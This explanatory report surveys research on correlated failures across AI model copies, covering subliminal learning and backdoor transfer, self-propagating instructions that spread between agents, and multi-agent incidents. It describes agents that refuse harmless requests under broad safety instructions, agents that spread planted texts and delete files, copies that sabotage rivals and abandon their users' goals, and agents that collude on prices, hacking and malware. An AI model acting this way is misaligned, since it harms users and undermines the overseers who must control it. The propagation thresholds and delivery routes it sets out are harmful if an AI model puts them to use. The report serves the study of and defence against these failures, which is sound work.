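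OpenAI's users kept their access but got a different model, while Anthropic's users lost access to a model whose behavior hadn't changed. Withdrawal was also faster, because nobody had to work out what was wrong with the model or train a better one.

That speed would be valuable against a misaligned population, but it also makes mistakes more damaging. Anthropic said the order was a misunderstanding and had recalled a model used by hundreds of millions of people. The order also cut off the organisations that used Mythos 5 for defence, so an attacker might gain by provoking such an order with a misleading report. Neither episode tested whether people could stop copies that were trying to stay running, because GPT-4o and the two Claude models did nothing to resist.

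### Copies on other people's computers

Both companies could act quickly because people reached the models through servers that the companies or their partners ran. Some developers instead publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on a private computer, even offline. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it, and closing the developer's own service doesn't affect copies running on other people's computers.

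Downloaded copies are therefore safe from a bad update like GPT-4o's, but they also don't receive fixes. A flaw in the released weights stays in every unmodified copy, and attackers can study it for as long as they like. Owners can retrain their copies, which makes the population more varied, but they can also use retraining to remove safeguards.

An order to a single company also does not affect other companies' models. Withdrawing Fable 5 did not limit Kimi K2.7, one of the models that could reproduce Fable 5's results in Anthropic's tests. Kimi comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company known for publishing its models' weights.

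The same gap limits a central shutdown of misaligned copies, which works only while every copy runs on computers that the developer or a cooperating company controls. If someone stole the weights, or an AI system managed to copy its own weights elsewhere, those copies would be as far out of reach as downloaded ones. The authorities would have to find the computers running them one by one.

### Different models, similar mistakes

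Using several different models is an obvious protection against common-cause failure, but how much it helps depends on how different their errors are. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. For each pair, they looked only at questions both models got wrong and counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer. This keeps accurate models from seeming similar just because they are usually right.

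In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so models guessing among them would have agreed a third of the time. In a set of 349 models, where most questions had nine wrong answers, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Models agreed more often if they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. Picking the best model from each company may therefore give less variety than expected.

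Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for a job. If the firms ranked people at random and independently, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Part of that gap is reasonable, because firms that judge applicants well should turn down many of the same people. But if the models underrate an applicant in the same way, every firm can turn that person down by mistake.

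Economists and computer scientists call this kind of uniformity *algorithmic monoculture*. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can benefit each decision-maker who adopts it but leave society worse off than noisier, independent judges would.

AI copies that work as agents seem to fail together even more. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports an experiment in which two agents ran on the same model. One failed 39.4% of its missions and the other 37.2%. At least one agent failed in 2,418 missions, and both failed in 2,177 of those (90%). If their failures had been independent, both would have failed in about 24% of the missions where at least one did.

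In that arrangement, one agent handed its work to the other, so some failures could have been passed on too. But the agents also tended to fail together when they worked separately and never saw each other's output. Using models from different companies weakened this link. Even in the weakest case the study measured, where agents from different companies worked separately, the odds that one agent failed were about 18 times as high when the other had failed.

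Part of this may come from the missions rather than the models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one should expect, and that hard questions can make unrelated models fail together. Suppose two agents always pass the easier half of the missions, and each independently fails 80% of the rest. Each then fails 40% of all missions, close to the measured rate, and both fail in two-thirds of the missions where at least one does. Difficulty alone could therefore explain much of the 90%, though explaining all of it would require a bigger gap between easy and hard missions.

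For anyone relying on the agents, a mission that all of them fail is a common cause of failure, whatever the reason. But the remedy depends on the reason. A different model may help if the first has a blind spot, but not if the task is too hard for every available model.

Correlated forecasting errors can overstate the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three companies' models on 568 yes-or-no questions about events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 would be a perfect match. The models may well share blind spots, since they learned from much of the same internet text. But surprising events also cause errors among forecasters who have nothing in common. Two people who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors. The models had also apparently seen some of the answers in training, which would make them look more alike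 on those questions.

### A preference hidden in numbers

A model can also pick up a trait by training on another model's output. In experiments by Cloud and colleagues, a *teacher* model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed everything except the numbers and trained a *student* model on them, which strengthened the student's own preference for owls. They call this *subliminal learning*. They found this transfer only when the teacher and student came from the same base model, meaning they had the same weights before the extra training.

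Their explanation is that training on a teacher's output pushes the student's weights in the teacher's direction. When both start from the same weights, that push also transfers traits unrelated to the training text. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traced the effect to a single pattern of activity inside the model. An instruction to love cats shifts a teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and a student that learns to imitate the teacher's numbers acquires a similar shift. Other models represent cats differently, so the same numbers don't produce the same shift in them. A pattern taken from OLMo made OLMo worse at predicting the biased numbers that another model, Qwen, had written.

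In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much the two models have to share. They trained students on numbers from teachers that favoured a particular animal, and control students on numbers from models with no such preference. The table gives the proportion of students whose preference was stronger than every control's, and the typical gain among those students.

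| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared base therefore makes the transfer much stronger but isn't necessary. It mattered less when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of from finished text. With that method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and students from the teacher's own base had no consistent advantage. Developers often use such probabilities to train small models from large ones, so a trait could cross between models more easily in practice than the number experiments suggest. But most of the detailed tests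 used very small models and covered only preferences for things like animals, trees and colours.

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait during training, and every copy of that model then has it. Reading the numbers doesn't change a running copy's weights, so the trait doesn't pass between copies in use. This would suit an attacker, because removing suspicious text from the training data may not keep the trait out. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), other researchers have used the same route to transfer *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger.

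### Same weights, different behaviour

Copies of a model with the same weights can still behave differently. A model's response also depends on its *context*, which includes the system prompt, the conversation so far and any documents it has read. Copies may also have different tools, so a copy that can only answer questions can't delete a file, even if its judgement is bad. And models usually pick each word partly at random, so two copies can give different answers to the same question.

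In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. When they asked the student about its preferences under the same prompt, it mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers. The rate was 13% with an empty prompt and 0.9% with a prompt that identified it as Qwen, even though the weights were identical each time.

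Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is fragile. It disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights instead of a small add-on, although Tang and colleagues got it to work that way in a different model. Whichever finding is more typical, the wolf result is both good and bad for safety. A flaw that depends on a certain prompt affects only the copies given that prompt, but a tester who never tries it could miss the flaw in every copy.

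Random sampling protects against only some failures. If copies fail only because of an occasional unlucky choice of words, 1,000 copies with a 1% failure rate will have about 10 failures, much like independent agents. But if a certain kind of document raises each copy's chance of failing to 95%, and all the copies receive one on the same day, about 950 will fail, even though they still sample randomly. You can't predict this from the average failure rate on ordinary tasks.

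Contexts also often vary less than they could. A company may give all its copies the same system prompt and tools, so a change to that shared context can affect every copy even if the weights stay the same. OpenAI did this when it changed GPT-4o's system prompt on Sunday night, before it had restored the old weights. An attacker who could edit such a prompt would reach the same copies, and one who can't might still plant instructions in messages and files that agents pass around.

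Attempts to make the copies more varied have had mixed results. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which a language model wrote much less varied code than the code it was trained on. Changing the prompts and the amount of randomness did not fix this.

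## Instructions that spread from one AI agent to another

An instruction planted in a message or file normally affects only the agents that read it. A *self-propagating instruction* is text that causes AI agents that adopt it to pass it on to other agents, including ones the text's author can't contact. Unlike new weights, such text has to travel from agent to agent.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured how far text can spread from one AI agent to another. Some of their texts promoted a belief, while others called for an action. The researchers had tuned the texts to spread among agents running Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, so the results indicate what a determined attacker might achieve, not how often such text arises by accident.

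### Six agents on one project

The first experiment put six agents in a simulated software team. Five were ordinary coding agents that took tasks from a shared queue, worked on the same files and could message one another. The sixth, the seeded agent, had instructions to promote a belief and could only send messages. Each agent had 30 turns.

Two of the beliefs, concern for whales and for the welfare of AI systems, were fairly harmless. The harmful ones were that a particular country should dominate the world and that AI should dominate humans.

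The researchers used each coding agent's private memory file to determine whether the agent had adopted a belief. At the end, each agent received a message that it would soon lose its context and had one last turn to save what mattered. Another model then scored the file from 0 to 3. An agent counted as infected only if its file scored 3, which meant that the file clearly argued for the belief. The researchers had also tried judging the agents' behaviour and questioning them afterwards, but found those results noisy.

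The harmless beliefs spread among agents running nearly every model. Belief in AI welfare did not spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2 because they did not write it into their memory, which the researchers attribute mainly to the model's limited ability. Belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B or Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

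The shape of the network also affected adoption. In one version, the seeded agent could message all five others. In another, it could message only one, which then had to pass the belief to the rest. Adoption was low in the second version because the belief usually stopped at that agent.

Infected agents did more than write notes. In one trial with the whale text, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents wrote code to translate whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, but the agents had no email. In a trial with the AI supremacy text, Gemini agents abandoned their tasks, wrote manifestos and created scripts to keep them circulating. Agents with harmful beliefs often discussed converting or "purging" those that had not joined, but they rarely went much further. In just one of 20 trials, an agent sent commands to the cloud system it was running on.

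### Agents that forget each meeting

The seeded agent in the project could keep repeating its message, so Papadopoulos and colleagues designed a second experiment to test whether a text could spread without its original sender.

Agents met in pairs, each with its own isolated computer. They could exchange messages for 10 turns each before losing their context, so only their files carried information to the next meeting. The software loaded one of these files, which the agent could edit, into the agent's instructions every time the agent started. The researchers took this design from OpenClaw, a popular program for running personal AI agents.

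The first agent met each agent in a new batch separately. The agents it infected then met the next batch, and so on. Each step from one agent to the next is a *hop*. For texts that called for an action, a new agent counted as infected if its files contained the text's main content and instructions likely to make the agent pass the text on.

The researchers tested four texts, each instructing agents to take a different action, ranging from creating a file that advertised a cryptocurrency to deleting a user's files. All four spread among both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agents. The infection rate dropped slightly at the second hop and then stayed about the same.

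The outcome depended heavily on where an agent had saved the text. The table shows what happened when the first agent, or one infected later, met a new agent.

| Spreading agent | New agent infected | Spreading agent did not pass the text on | New agent did not adopt the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent (text in its instruction file) | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later agent with the text in its instruction file | 55% | 23% | 22% |
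| Later agent with the text in another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

About 88% of the later attempts to spread the text came from agents that had it in their instruction file. Agents that had it only in another file often overlooked or dismissed it when they next started. When they did pass it on, they infected the new agent slightly more than half the time. An agent that can't edit its own instructions is therefore likely to spread the text much less, even if it can save it elsewhere.

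### More than 1/p contacts

Whether a text spreads through a large population depends on how many new agents each carrier meets and how likely each meeting is to infect one. If each meeting infects a new agent with probability p, a carrier that meets k new agents infects kp of them on average. The number of new infections grows from round to round if kp is greater than 1.

Papadopoulos and colleagues illustrate their method with a hop that succeeds in one meeting out of six (p of about 0.16), so each infected agent has to meet more than about six others for the text to keep spreading. In their measurements, agents with the text in their instruction file had a success rate of 55%, so the threshold was just under two contacts. For agents with the text in another file, the threshold was about six.

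Small differences around the threshold compound with each round. Suppose 100 agents are infected and p is 0.16. If each infected agent meets six new agents, the first 100 infect 96 on average, and those infect about 92. The tenth round produces only about 66 new infections. If each meets seven, the first round produces 112 new infections on average and the tenth about 311.

These are averages, so a text can die out by chance even above the threshold. If p is 0.16, a single infected agent that meets seven others has a 30% chance of infecting none of them. The spread also slows once many agents are infected, because carriers then meet fewer uninfected agents.

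An agent that sends a text keeps its own copy, and the recipient's copy can be just as complete, whereas the fipronil on a sprayed ant runs out as it spreads. The tenth agent in a chain can therefore be as infectious as the second, and the number of infected agents is limited only by how many receive the text and follow its instructions.

This also makes infections harder to clear, because after someone cleans an agent's files, the agent can catch the same text again from another agent. Papadopoulos and colleagues warn that once a text has infected a sizeable share of a network, people would have to reset most of the infected agents at once, unless they could make agents immune.

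### How the message changes

A text can keep spreading after it has lost its original meaning. The researchers followed belief-promoting texts through up to 10 hops between agents and asked the infected agents questions to reveal the belief. Some texts kept most of their content. Others continued to infect new agents just as effectively, but the agents' answers showed less and less of the original belief.

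One text initially promoted American dominance, but after it had been passed between agents several times, they were describing their dependence on a common type of computer hardware and the Linux operating system. Another text, about AI welfare, lost its position on AI rights but kept an appeal to treat the next agent as a real mind.

The researchers give two reasons. Agents often merged the text with their existing instructions, which told them to be helpful. They also reworded it, which tended to make it more acceptable to the next agent. An attacker's text may therefore spread widely but no longer do what it was meant to do, whereas fipronil remains the same poison however far it spreads.

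Texts that agents copied word for word changed less. In a longer test, all four action texts lasted 20 hops. Two of them accumulated changes, while most surviving copies of the other two were identical to the original. The researchers tested some of the altered versions in 50 new meetings each and found that a few spread better than the text they came from.

Any version of a text that infects more agents leaves more copies, so natural selection can make the text more contagious without anyone improving it. But the test favoured this process, because only infected agents went on to the next round and the researchers deleted every file except the one containing the text.

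### What stopped the spread

In the most effective defence, Papadopoulos and colleagues added a short paragraph to the agents' instructions, warning them about self-spreading text and telling them not to pass it on. None of the four action texts spread among agents with this warning. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the infected one to remove the text from its own instructions.

They then tested more than 150 new texts designed to get past the warning, using Claude Haiku 4.5. None spread beyond one hop. The researchers' explanation is that agents soon stop passing on a text unless it clearly asks them to, and the warning tells them to look for exactly this request. They don't rule out that a more sophisticated attack could succeed.

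Having work to do also helped, mainly by distracting the agents. Infected agents often found unfinished coding tasks in their files, went back to them and failed to pass the text on. Agents with no task and almost empty instructions were the most susceptible. Giving an agent a strong personality, such as a pirate's, did not reliably protect it. Agents were more suspicious when told they were meeting others through a social network.

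Some models resisted without a warning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the text even when the researchers had put it in the model's own instructions. It removed the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its instructions were empty. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to the action texts as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, although it had resisted AI supremacy in the software team. Capable models are therefore not always resistant, and a model that resists one kind of text may still spread another.

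Resistant agents also protect the others. If half the agents a carrier meets always refuse the text, the average p halves and the threshold doubles. With an initial p of 55%, the threshold would rise from just under two contacts to nearly four.

Extra hops are a less dependable defence. They stopped most texts in the software team, but the researchers had tuned those texts for a network in which the seeded agent could reach every other agent. Some texts tuned for the chain survived 10 or 20 hops.

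### A search for real outbreaks

Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for this kind of spread outside the laboratory on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They started with 1.4 million posts dated up to 18 March 2026 and removed those from a large spam campaign, which left about 700,000. A keyword search narrowed these to about 35,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then picked out some 2,000 posts, by about 400 authors, that seemed intended to start a self-propagating message.

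The researchers searched for other posts with the same links, phrases or general content. In nearly every cluster that at first looked like an outbreak, one or a few accounts had written most of the posts.

The clearest example was a message inviting agents to post in a particular forum and to repeat the invitation in their future posts. Seven accounts wrote most of these messages, at such regular intervals that one person probably controlled them all. A few other agents complied. Their posts stopped soon after the seven accounts did, so the invitation had probably spread only to agents that got it directly from those accounts.

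A mock religion called Crustafarianism came closer to spreading by itself. Other agents kept posting about it for a while after its main promoter slowed down. But the religion was also popular with people online, some of whom may have told their agents to join in.

The search could have missed messages that used none of the keywords. But a separate experiment also suggests that instructions are hard to spread on a social network. The researchers built a small imitation of Moltbook and tried to spread texts through its posts. Some posts infected the agents that read them, but those agents then wrote weaker versions, none of which infected another agent. The only partial success relied on an ordinary malicious program to change the agents' files.

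A post can reach far more agents than a private conversation, which should make the threshold easier to pass. On the imitation network, the wider reach didn't help because p fell to almost zero after the first hop. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the danger "real but currently limited". They add that an attacker could flood a network like Moltbook with automated posts instead, and that self-propagating text would be more useful for reaching agents deep inside a company's network.

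### Three other experiments

Two years earlier, Lee and Tiwari (2024) had shown in *Prompt Infection* that instructions could spread between agents. They simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs, starting with one infected agent. The instruction reached every agent in an average of 4.7 turns in the smallest town and about 11 in the largest. If each agent talks to one other per turn, the number infected can at most double, so 50 agents would need at least six turns.

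That speed depended on the agents' memory. When the memory system rated the instruction as important and kept retrieving it for them, every agent became infected. Otherwise, the number of infected agents soon fell to zero.

Lee and Tiwari also compared two OpenAI models in a simulated office application. GPT-4o was better than the older GPT-3.5 at recognising and ignoring the attack, but it was also better at carrying out the malicious instructions when it followed them. GPT-3.5 often made mistakes that stopped the spread. The attack also succeeded about 20% less often when agents saw only part of the earlier conversation.

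Agents can also influence each other without giving instructions. An effect related to subliminal learning can pass a preference from one agent to another through conversation, without any training. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) passed a hidden preference for an animal along a chain of six agents that all ran the same small Qwen model. They excluded the few conversations that mentioned the animal. To control for the general effect of conversation, they compared the results with chains that discussed randomly chosen numbers.

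On average, the first agent named lions about 20 times as often as the first agent in the comparison chains, the second about six times as often, and the sixth about twice as often. The effect was still statistically significant at the sixth agent for only three of the 10 animals tested. Unlike text that agents copy word for word, this influence weakened along the chain, much as shared food does among ants.

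The same method had a much smaller effect on truthfulness. In a chain of three agents, the last one answered 73.8% of questions correctly when the researchers had tried to make the first less truthful, and 74.2% when they had tried to make it more truthful. This difference is too small to matter much in practice, but the warning that worked so well against explicit instructions might not help against this method, because the messages never mention the preference they pass on. The link between a number and an animal differs between models, so a group of agents running on different models should be harder to influence.

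*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported much higher success rates on OpenClaw itself. Papadopoulos and colleagues cite this work under its earlier title, *ClawWorm*. The study tested five models in 2,250 trials on an isolated network. A trial counted as a success only if the target saved the text, carried out the harmful action after a restart and tried to infect others. This happened in 63% of trials overall, ranging from 40% with Kimi K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax M2.5.

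Success also depended on how the text arrived, averaging 82% for add-on packages, 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. In chains of up to five hops, direct messages lasted an average of 3.0 hops and add-on packages 4.8. Agents had to reproduce the direct messages themselves, which gradually weakened the wording, while the packages stayed the same.

These rates allow up to three attempts on each target. With Kimi K2.5, the first attempt succeeded 22% of the time, so an infected agent that tried only once on each target would need to meet more than about 4.5 others for the text to spread. With three attempts, that number falls to 2.5.

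Some agents refused to carry out the harmful action but still passed the text on. They are a little like ants that carry a slow poison before they become ill, except that these agents may never show any symptoms. Blocking harmful actions therefore limits the damage but may not stop the spread.

Zhang and colleagues projected how infection would spread among 40,000 agents if each met five others per cycle. Even if every agent ran Kimi K2.5, about 95% would be infected in the long run if people cleaned 5% of the infected agents per cycle. If people cleaned half of the infected agents per cycle, the share would still be 37% for Kimi K2.5 and 58% for MiniMax M2.5. But the projection assumes that agents mix freely, that all are equally susceptible and that none becomes immune. The failed outbreaks on Moltbook suggest that real contacts can be much less effective at spreading infection.

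Running each agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what it can change, stopped the attack completely. OpenClaw already offers sandboxing, but the controls that would have broken the cycle of infection were off in every public set-up that Zhang and colleagues examined.

### Safer agents that help less

A defence can also make agents less willing to help each other. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, tested this in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven AI agents. Once the agents had started work, one received a message meant to make the team cause an explosion. The researchers ran 36 simulations for each defence with each of five OpenAI models.

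The researchers tried two kinds of defence. One was a general safety instruction, which told agents to beware of suspicious messages and, in one version, also to help stop them from spreading. The other was a false memory of having dealt safely with a different harmful message, either by refusing or by refusing and warning others. The researchers separately tested whether the defences made agents less cooperative by giving them unusual but harmless requests.

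| Defence | Simulations without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Instruction to beware | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Instruction to beware and stop the spread | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| False memory of refusing | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| False memory of refusing and warning others | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The safety instructions prevented some explosions but also made agents refuse many harmless requests. The false memories gave similar protection without measurably reducing cooperation. An example of how to handle a harmful message may have helped the agents distinguish harmful messages from merely unusual ones.

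Results varied widely between models around these averages. For the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, both instructions prevented every explosion, but acceptance of harmless requests fell from 91.7% to 26.1% with one and 16.7% with the other. The false memory of refusing also prevented every explosion in this model, without reducing acceptance. With GPT-3.5, the instructions led to more explosions than no defence.

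These models are now old, and accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of teamwork. But the results raise the question of whether the warning in *Mind Viruses* made agents less cooperative, which the paper does not report. The warning is about a specific kind of request, so it may reduce cooperation less than a general instruction to be suspicious, but it could still lead agents to reject a legitimate request to pass something on, such as a security notice. Black garden ants face a similar problem when they change their contacts after exposure to a fungus, because those contacts can also bring food.

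A group can reach the wrong answer by trusting too much or too little. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), an agent relied on reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Claude Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Claude Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

In another experiment, groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts that favoured the right one were split among them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. To do well in both experiments, an agent has to doubt a source that contradicts the others but listen to a colleague who disagrees with the group. Making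 agents more suspicious in general would therefore help in the first experiment but hurt in the second.

### Copies that sabotage each other

Copies of the same model don't automatically work together. Anthropic told three instances of one Claude model to rewrite the same piece of server software on a shared computer, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. The researchers watched them for four hours and repeated the test 120 times with each model.

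With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, disguised their own software as a rival's, and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work. They had the same weights, but their instructions gave them incompatible goals.

Most conflicts between Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents and between Claude Opus 4.6 agents ended with one agent locking out the others, or never ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of conflicts ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had locked out the others and then let them back in. The agents that reached a truce often apologised, removed their harmful software and asked a person to decide. In several Mythos 5 trials, the agents held a contest to find the fastest version, and the losers gave up the goals their users had set.

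Similar behaviour can cause trouble even when agents have no reason to fight. In another Anthropic experiment, agents had to share a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They all began checking it up to 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. But agents setting prices for competing businesses quickly agreed not to undercut one another, and they matched prices even without a private way to communicate.

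Agents have also cooperated in harmful ways outside such experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes OpenAI agents that secretly coordinated to hack another company, and Anthropic agents that coordinated while pressing the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malware. The paper suggests that when a situation gives rise to misaligned behaviour, the behaviour may appear in many instances at once. If so, copies could start working towards the same harmful goal without persuading one another.
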